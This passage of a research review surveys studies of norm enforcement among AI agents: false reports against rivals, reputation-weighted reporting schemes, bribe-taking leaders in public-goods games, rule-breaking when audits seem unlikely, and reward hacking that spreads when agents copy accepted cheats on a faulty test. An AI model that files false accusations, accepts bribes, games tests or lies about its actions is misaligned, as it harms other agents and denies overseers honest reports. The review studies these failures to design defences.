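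When agents write the entries, each entry is a claim, and its author may gain if others believe it. Clark and colleagues expected agents to report honestly as long as their reports don't affect their own records. That condition isn't enough among competitors, because an agent can gain from a rival's punishment even if its own record stays the same.

### Three places to report a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem with language-model agents in three simulated environments:

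- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product. Sixty-four simulated users vote for their favourite posts, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- In a chatbot contest, 16 to 64 agents meet in pairs and answer the same user request. Five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner gets a reward of 1. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
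- In a fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. The stock grows fastest, by 225 fish per round, when the lake is half full. Twenty agents could therefore catch about 11 each indefinitely, but each may take up to 100. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds. Half the agents were meant to comply with the norms and half were not. Some non-compliant agents were models fine-tuned (trained further) on bad advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with the three environments. The compliant agents in those runs had similar training on good advice and secure code. The other non-compliant agents were models with hostile instructions, which ranged from winning at all costs to deliberately misusing reports. None of the agents trained during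 play, but they could adapt to what they had seen in the last five rounds.

In any round, an agent could report others for violating the norms and give its reasons. Reporting was free, whereas a complaint to the merchants' registry required a fee. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. Only the platform could read the full record. The agents could see which agents had been removed, but not who had reported whom or which reports had proved correct.

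### When any report is enough

The first mechanism, Naive, removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned non-compliant agents filed many false reports, although their training had not covered reporting. The platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators, which made enforcement useless.

In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly accurately, and the platform removed violators faster than compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A marketing agent benefits from the removal of any competitor, whereas a fisher benefits especially from the removal of those that overfish. A larger share of violators does not explain the difference, since their judge found violations by 55% of agents in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot contest. But every fisher could see the size of the others'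 catches, which may also have made violations easier to recognise.

Other results suggest that the agents did not weigh their gains very precisely. With 16 marketing agents, removing one raises the average number of votes per agent from 4 to 4.27. With 64 agents, removing one raises it only from 1 to 1.02, yet the rate of false reports was almost the same. In the chatbot contest, removing an average rival can improve an agent's place on the leaderboard but doesn't raise its expected reward, because it still plays one match per round. Some fine-tuned agents nevertheless wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting others to reduce competition.

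Agents with hostile instructions, however, filed false reports in the fishery. Even those told only to win aggressively filed so many that most agents were gone within three rounds. A shared resource therefore doesn't guarantee honest reports.

Ye and Steinhardt also found the main pattern for fine-tuned agents when they used a different base model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing environment, increasing the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports.

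### Checking the report

The simplest remedy is to verify reports before acting on them. In the Checked mechanism, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the norms, the reporter's reasons and the target's actions in the last three rounds. The platform removes the target only if this verifier finds a clear violation. But every report requires a check, and an agent whose false report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

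The Backfire mechanism adds a rule that the platform removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects. This soon stops an agent that keeps filing false reports. But it also creates another way for punishment to be misdirected, because the platform removes a compliant agent that makes one honest mistake or reports a real violation that the verifier fails to recognise.

### Scoring the reporter

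The platform can keep a reliability score for each reporter, based on how often its past reports proved accurate. The standard method is the Beta-Binomial model, which assumes a reporter has an unknown probability of being right, starts with a prior belief about that probability, and updates the belief each time a report proves accurate or inaccurate.

Suppose the prior is uniform, so that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This is equivalent to starting the count with one accurate report and one false one. After three accurate reports and one false one, the estimate is (1 + 3)/(2 + 4) = 4/6. If the platform counts a false report double, the estimate falls to (1 + 3)/(2 + 3 + 2) = 4/7.

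Ye and Steinhardt use a more trusting prior, equivalent to two accurate reports and one false one. In their RepVote mechanism, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has a score of

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3, and the same record of three accurate reports and one false one gives 5/7.

Each report adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion score, and the platform runs a check only when suspicion reaches 2/3. One new agent can trigger a check, but two agents are needed if each has a score of 1/3. After the check, the platform updates the score of every agent that reported the target and resets the target's suspicion score to zero. The verifier still decides whether the target broke a norm, but the platform no longer has to check every report from an unreliable source.

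An agent can still exploit RepVote by mixing accurate reports with false ones. If a third of its reports are false, its score stays at 2/3, as high as a newcomer's. The EscRepVote mechanism prevents this by counting the first false report three times, the second six times, the third nine times and so on:

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

The table shows the scores for an agent with three accurate reports. The middle rule, with a fixed triple weight, appears in Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis but not in their simulations.

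| False reports | Equal weight (RepVote) | Fixed triple weight | Escalating weight (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Escalation also makes lost trust harder to regain. Under EscRepVote, an agent needs 6 accurate reports to offset one false report and bring its score back to 2/3, 18 to offset two, and 36 to offset three. Under RepVote, it needs two accurate reports per false one. An agent that files 300 reports and keeps its score at or above 2/3 throughout can include up to 100 false ones with equal weights, 42 with the fixed triple weight, and 9 with escalating weights.

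The same severity would eventually harm honest reporters. Ye and Steinhardt prove that, under escalation, the score of an agent with any constant rate of false reports falls towards zero. An honest agent that is wrong 5% of the time would have a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. This matters little in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a permanent record would need some way to drop old mistakes. The proof does not cover verifier errors or agents that change their strategy as their score changes.

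### How the mechanisms compared

Throughout each simulation, Ye and Steinhardt measured the share of violators that the platform had removed and the share of compliant agents that it had wrongly removed. Their best mechanism wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as Naive did when both removed the same share of violators.

They also combined the two rates into one score, which compares each mechanism with random removal. A score of 1 is no better than random. If the two rates rose in constant proportion, a score of 3 would mean that violators were three times as likely to be removed as compliant agents. The best score in each row is in bold.

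| Environment and non-compliant agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing: fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing: told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing: given a hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing: told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
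| Chatbots: fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots: told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots: given a hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots: told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery: fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery: told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
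| Fishery: given a hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery: told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Verification helped in every setting but the last, where Checked did no better than Naive. Backfire did best in five settings, all with agents whose instructions encouraged misuse of reports. Such agents file many false reports, and under Backfire each one can get its author removed. But with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot contest, Backfire did worse than random removal.

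Under EscRepVote, a false report reduces the reporter's influence but never removes it. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77, so Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to designers who don't know what kind of misconduct to expect. That is a sensible choice for avoiding bad outcomes, but Backfire has a higher average score across the 12 settings, 3.03 compared with 2.76 for EscRepVote.

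Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt tried other penalty weights, with four seeds per setting, the result for the chatbot agents told to win rose from 3.13 at a weight of 3 to 6.61 at 5, then fell to 3.64 at 7. They attribute such jumps to variation between seeds. A weight of 3 gave the best result in six of nine settings, and a weight of 1 was never best. But without a simulation of the fixed triple weight, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from escalation.

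Reliability scores also did not always reduce checking. EscRepVote used fewer verifier tokens (the units of text a language model processes) than Checked in eight settings, and its use ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's.

### Who decides that a report is false

All these results depend on language models as judges. To evaluate the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5 mini to decide which agents had violated a norm, and they counted a report as false if GPT-5 mini had not flagged the reported agent. They compared its decisions with those of a stronger, more expensive system based on GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, but GPT-5 mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the GPT-5.4 system found.

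Among the agents that the cheaper judge cleared, the stronger one found that 13% had committed violations in marketing, 28% in the chatbot contest and 37% in the fishery. Ye and Steinhardt point out that their violation rates are therefore probably too low. Their counts of false reports could also be too high, since some reports against these agents were presumably accurate.

The verifier inside the mechanisms is a much smaller model, and unlike the judge, it can't read the agents' reasoning. A reliability score therefore measures how often this small model agrees with a reporter. An agent that reports subtle violations could lose influence if the verifier misses them, while one that reports only what the verifier recognises would gain influence. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might try to mislead the verifier, but they did not test this.

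The definition of a compliant agent is also a problem, because the marketing norms cover advertisements but not false reports. An agent that posts honest advertisements but makes false accusations can therefore count as compliant, and removing it then counts as an error. This could make Backfire look worse than it is.

These agents also start with much more knowledge than reinforcement learners. They can read norms in plain language and already understand what an accusation is. An agent that learns only from reward would first have to discover that reporting a rival gets the rival removed. It might well discover this if the gain were large enough, but these experiments don't test that.

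### Dishonest gossip among learning agents

Much less is known about lying among reinforcement-learning agents. Wu and Silva assume that agents share their opinions truthfully, as do Song and colleagues in their main experiments with COOPER. Song and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which ten COOPER agents could manipulate the opinions they shared, and cooperation fell from 73% to 47%.

Cooperation can also show such a drop when all gossip is honest. It reached only 48% when agents started with random opinions of one another instead of neutral ones, and 38% when they all started with the best possible opinions.

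To limit the damage, Song and colleagues suggest that each agent keep a trust score for every neighbour and raise or lower it according to how well the neighbour's gossip matches what the agent later sees. This would work like the platform's reliability score, but without a central verifier. It would be slower because an agent can check gossip about a stranger only after meeting that stranger or seeing it act.

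Learning whom to trust has worked in a simpler task. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), agents had to reach agreement although some of them were unreliable. When each agent learned independently which neighbours to trust and which to ignore, the group reached agreement significantly more often. However, agents ended up trusting few of their neighbours, and trust was often one-sided.

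An agent can also judge each message separately, which helps when a usually reliable source sends a bad one. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) trains a classifier to weight incoming messages using the receiver's observations and memory. During training, a message counts as reliable if it points the receiver towards the best action. This test assumes the agents already have well-trained policies, so the method would be hard to use while a group is still working out its norms.

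Language-model agents can compare gossip with their own experience without special training. In their donation game, Zhu and colleagues included two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models tested, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two colluders. When donors reported on their own conduct, models with strong reasoning mostly donated and reported honestly, while weaker ones sometimes kept the money and said they had donated, which lowered their later earnings. However, in the researchers' theoretical model, cooperation collapses if every recipient lies.

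Simulations with programmed liars show how liars can make false gossip harder to detect. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), an aggressive agent that repeatedly attacked another seriously damaged its target's reputation and the target's opinion of itself. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) uses agents that estimate one another's honesty from counts of honest and dishonest statements, much as RepVote does with reports. Its liars exaggerate the honesty of agents likely to speak well of them and understate their critics' honesty, but they keep each lie close to what they think the listener already believes. A trust score based on later observations would expose a crude lie much sooner than a series of small exaggerations, because each exaggeration looks like an ordinary mistake.

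## What happens when enforcement decisions are made public

An accurate public record can still do harm if it shows that offenders go unpunished. Stafford and Warr (1993), in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, argue that people learn about punishment from their own punishments and escapes from punishment, and from those of others. When sanctions are private, an agent learns only from its own. A public record adds those of other agents, because the record, as Vinitsky and colleagues define it, includes the times when an agent could have punished and didn't.

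### When accurate information encourages offending

Suppose five agents have 10 points each, and every point put into a common pool returns 0.5 to each of them. An agent that keeps all its points ends up with 5 more than if it had contributed them. Now suppose a leader fines 40% of these free riders 10 points each and never fines contributors. The average fine is then 4 points, so free riding still gains an agent 1 point on average. If every agent free rides once and learns only from its own result, the 40% that were fined will stop. With a public record of the fines, every agent can work out this average gain, so none has a reason to stop.

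If the leader fines 70% of free riders, the average fine is 7 and the record has the opposite effect. The 30% who were not fined learn from the record that most free riders are, so they stop free riding too. The effect of an accurate record therefore depends on how good enforcement is and on what agents believed before they read it.

Some groups may do better if their members don't know how limited enforcement is. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, points out that the American and British tax authorities could not prosecute widespread evasion, yet most people pay. Many of them may never discover that they could cheat. Agents that infer norms from a log of sanctions face a further risk. Under the Classifier Norm Model, they take an unpunished offence as a sign of approval, and the bandwagon effect could then spread leniency.

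### Games with a leader who sets fines

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) tested disclosure in 4,320 games among language-model agents. Each game had five players, one of whom was the leader for all 15 rounds. Every player received 10 points per round and could contribute to a pool that returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to each player for every point contributed. The leader then saw what each player had contributed and could fine the others, up to a fixed total per round. The leader lost no points by fining, so these games have no second-order free-rider problem. The fined points left the game, which lowered the group's earnings.

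All the agents in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, with instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders had no other instructions. Others were also responsible for maximising the group's earnings, and a third set had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

Without disclosure, members saw only their own results. They could still work out the total contribution. For example, if the return was 0.5 and a member got 15 points back, the pool must have held 30. But they didn't know who had contributed or whom the leader had fined. Disclosure showed them both for every earlier round.

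In a third of the games, players could not pay one another, so these games come closest to testing a public sanction record. The table shows the group's average earnings per round, with each figure based on 120 games. A group earns 50 if nobody contributes and, averaged over the three rates of return, 125 if everybody contributes everything. The last column divides each difference by its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations. A difference with a ratio below about 2 could easily be due to chance.

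| Model and leader's goal | Hidden | Disclosed | Difference | Ratio to standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: own earnings | 92.5 | 98.4 | +5.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: own and group | 84.8 | 88.6 | +3.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: group first | 97.2 | 98.3 | +1.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5: own earnings | 83.3 | 81.8 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5: own and group | 75.1 | 74.1 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
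| Claude Haiku 5.5: group first | 65.6 | 70.0 | +4.4 | 1.5 |

None of these differences clearly exceeds the noise. The largest is 5.9 points, between two sets of games with standard deviations of about 34, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The average over all six rows is a gain of 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.7.

This calculation is probably too strict because each row pools games with three rates of return and two limits on fines, so much of the spread comes from differences between settings. A test that compared games with the same settings could detect smaller effects. Baltaji and Varshney report no such test for these games. In games with payments, they find a gap of 6.2 points significant (p = 0.022), even though its ratio on the simple calculation is also only 1.4. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from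 disclosure but don't establish one, and they make a large average loss unlikely.

### When members can pay the leader

In another third of the games, players could send private payments to one another, including to the leader. With disclosure, everyone could see the payments that members had offered the leader and whether the leader had accepted them. In the remaining games, one member followed a fixed script, contributing nothing and offering the leader a small payment every round. Bold marks a statistically significant change.

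| Model and leader's goal | Payments possible: hidden | Disclosed | Persistent free rider: hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: own earnings | 84.7 | **78.5** | 72.2 | **61.2** |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: own and group | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | **58.5** |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: group first | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5: own earnings | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | **58.0** |
| Claude Haiku 5.5: own and group | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | **56.5** |
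| Claude Haiku 5.5: group first | 63.2 | **69.0** | 61.5 | **56.2** |

When payments were possible, disclosure significantly lowered earnings in one row, raised them in another and made no clear difference in the other four. The loss is less certain than the gain. Even if disclosure had no effect, six tests would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.022 about one time in eight.

A plausible explanation for the loss is that members learned from the record that they could pay the leader and stop contributing. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna fined free riders much less if the free riders had paid them, even when instructed to put the group first. With disclosure, members' offers became several times as large, and their contributions under self-interested leaders fell by 22%. In games without payments, disclosure under the same leaders was associated with a gain of about 6 points, so what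 the record revealed seems to have mattered more than whether it existed.

Members running on Claude Haiku 5.5 hardly ever paid the leader, so their games with payments were nearly a repeat of their games without them. Under leaders who put the group first, disclosure raised earnings by 4.4 points in the first set of games and 5.8 in the second, and members' contributions rose from about 2 points to 2.8 both times. The two results together are better evidence of a real benefit than either alone, although these groups were contributing very little to begin with.

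Disclosure can also change how the punisher behaves. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), language-model agents punished selfish behaviour 64.8% of the time when others could see their decision and 48.9% of the time in private. By contrast, when payments were possible, leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed 20% to 64% less in fines under disclosure. The results may differ because punishing could earn an agent trust in the first study, whereas these leaders kept their position whatever the members thought of them.

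### One free rider in full view

The losses were much more consistent when the group contained the scripted free rider. Disclosure significantly lowered earnings in five of six rows, by between 4.5% and 15.2%, and most of the p-values are so small that chance is an unlikely explanation.

A free rider reduces earnings even if nobody reacts to it, because its own contribution is missing. Baltaji and Varshney calculated this part separately. If an ordinary member contributes c̄ on average and each contributed point returns ρ to each of the five players, replacing that member with a free rider lowers average earnings per player by

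$$B=\left(\rho-\tfrac15\right)\bar c$$

For example, with ρ = 0.5 and c̄ = 5, B is 1.5 points per player, or 7.5 for the group. Any loss beyond B comes from the others responding by contributing less or fining more.

Without disclosure, this extra loss was 2 to 9% of earnings in five of the six rows, and in the sixth the group made up part of the missing contribution. With disclosure, the extra loss was 11 to 17% in every row. Groups on GPT-5.6 Luna again contributed less and made more payments to the leader.

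Groups on Claude Haiku 5.5 are more troubling. Their leaders generally punished and their ordinary members almost never paid anyone, yet contributions fell by 17% under self-interested leaders and 38% under leaders who put the group first. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing a free rider can discourage the others, even if the leader fines it. The others may take an agent that keeps free riding after every fine as proof that fines don't work.

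It is hard to tell which information caused the harm, because members learned at the same time who had contributed, who had offered to pay the leader, how the leader had responded and whom it had fined. Even in the games without payments, disclosure revealed contributions along with fines. A group that saw only the fines might have behaved differently. Baltaji and Varshney acknowledge this limitation and suggest varying which actions are visible.

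### The same game with people

The design comes from a 2017 experiment by Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues. It had 274 participants in Canada, in groups of four to seven, with a new leader chosen at random each round. Contributions fell by 25% when players could pay the leader. The researchers then tried two kinds of transparency. The partial version revealed only the leader's own contribution. The full version also revealed each player's contribution and payment, without names, and the leader's decision in each case.

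The next table shows the change, in standard deviations, in contributions compared with the hidden version of the game with payments. A strong leader could take three points from a player for every point spent on punishment, and a weak leader only one. Each contributed point returned 0.3 points to each player when returns were poor and 0.6 when they were rich.

| | Partial transparency | Full transparency |
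|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, poor returns | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Strong leader, poor returns | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Weak leader, rich returns | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Strong leader, rich returns | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency clearly helped in three of the four settings, but in most of those, contributions stayed lower than in games without payments. In the fourth, where leaders were weak and returns poor, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency made matters slightly worse. Muthukrishna argues that transparency reveals what people actually do, which improves behaviour only if they already disapprove of paying leaders or if contributing can be made worthwhile, and otherwise confirms that contributing is a mistake.

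People thus responded better to full transparency than the language-model agents did, but differences between the two games could explain this. The human groups changed leaders every round, and a human leader who accepted a player's payment could not also punish that player. The language-model agents had the same leader for 15 rounds, so a leader's leniency in round 3 was a good reason to expect leniency in round 4. Baltaji and Varshney varied the leader's power and the returns, but their main comparisons average over these settings. Disclosure might also have helped their agents when leaders were strong and returns were high, but the averages would not show it.

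The human experiment tested transparency only in games where payments gave leaders a conflict of interest, so it doesn't show whether transparency helps when leaders have no such conflict.

### Showing the punishment alone

In *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation*, Xiao and Houser (2006) isolated the effect of making punishment visible. Groups of four played a public goods game for 30 rounds, and every player always saw the others' contributions without names. In two versions, the rules cut the lowest contributor's earnings by up to 10% in a random half of the rounds. Only the punished player found out in the private version, while in the public version everyone learned that a low contributor had lost money, and how much, but not who it was.

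Without punishment, contributions fell from about two-thirds of what players had to about one-third. With private punishment, they fell further, to a fifth. With public punishment, they hardly declined until the last few rounds. Players contributed everything in 34% of decisions without punishment, 3% with private punishment and 27% with public punishment. Each version had only six groups, but the differences are large.

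Deterrence can't explain the result, at least for players who care only about money. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything earns 25 and loses at most 2.5 to punishment, which still leaves more than the 20 they would have earned by contributing. Xiao and Houser also checked whether publicity made people overestimate the risk of punishment. They ran a private version that punished in every round, and contributions were nearly the same as when private punishment occurred in half the rounds. They conclude that public punishment reminds everyone of the norm.

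This experiment is close to a best case for publicity. The players knew the exact odds of punishment beforehand, so publicity could not reveal that enforcement was weaker than they had thought. No leader decided whom to spare, and the penalty always fell on someone who had contributed the least.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how news of a single enforcement case affected compliance. Twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier under an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier that met the rule charged $2,400 more than the cheapest one that didn't. When the instructions described audits as unlikely, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast followed the rule 8% of the time. Adding a message that another office had just paid a fine raised this to 92%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from 12% to 80%. A message that the other office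 had broken the rule and escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two models.

News of punishment may therefore have a stronger effect than news that someone escaped punishment, but the two messages were not equivalent. In the punishment message, the assistant also read that the legal department wanted it to keep the fine in mind, which comes close to an instruction. Where compliance was already near zero, news of an escape could hardly lower it.

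Okamoto and colleagues also found that telling a model about weak enforcement can make it comply less than telling it nothing about enforcement. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the rule was a plain command. When the instructions added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time. With likely audits and a $7,200 fine, it always complied again. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the expected fine is $480, much less than the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule. If "likely" means an 80% chance, the expected fine is $5,760. Five of the twelve models did not act on this calculation and always complied despite the weak penalty.

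Some agents do not respond to either kind of news. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one language-model agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. Other agents reading a record full of its punishments would see many offences and no sign that punishment stops them.

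### Learning how to offend

An observer can also learn how to commit the offence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems that included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. In most of the 17 experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, which usually labelled each one as accepted or rejected.

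Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the record labelled as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably deter agents that saw it in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record, 59 (34%) cheated anyway. It is less clear how many of them would have cheated without seeing it, because the rates in another experiment fell on both sides of 34%. In that experiment, 6% of agents with nothing in the record cheated, but 44% of agents working alone did so when the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

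A cleaner comparison comes from an experiment that added one line to the record, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. That line closely resembles an entry in a public sanction record. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%, so news of the penalty deterred some agents, but about two-thirds still copied an offence they knew had been punished.

Vaid offers two explanations for the spread of cheating, and both probably apply. The first is that an accepted cheat looks like permission, which is why removing the approval helps. The second is that the record shows a method that works, and agents can still learn the method when the record marks the cheat as rejected. In the berry game, any agent already knows how to plant the wrong colour, so a log of punishments doesn't reveal a new way to cheat. The risk is greater when an offence takes skill and the record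 describes it in enough detail to copy.

A record can also encourage cheating when it contains no offences, if it shows that following the rules leads to failure. When the record showed six honest teammates whose programs had all failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

Cheating also spread when agents could see only a few others. Vaid placed 256 agents in a network where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the other agents cheated, so a persistent cheat does not always cause cheating to spread.

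Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record had no labels, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 64% to 21%. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A group that relies on such warnings needs some protection against false reports by peers.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. For more susceptible models, Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. A less drastic option would be to keep the entry and its penalty but leave out the code, so that other agents could learn what the group punishes without learning how to do it.
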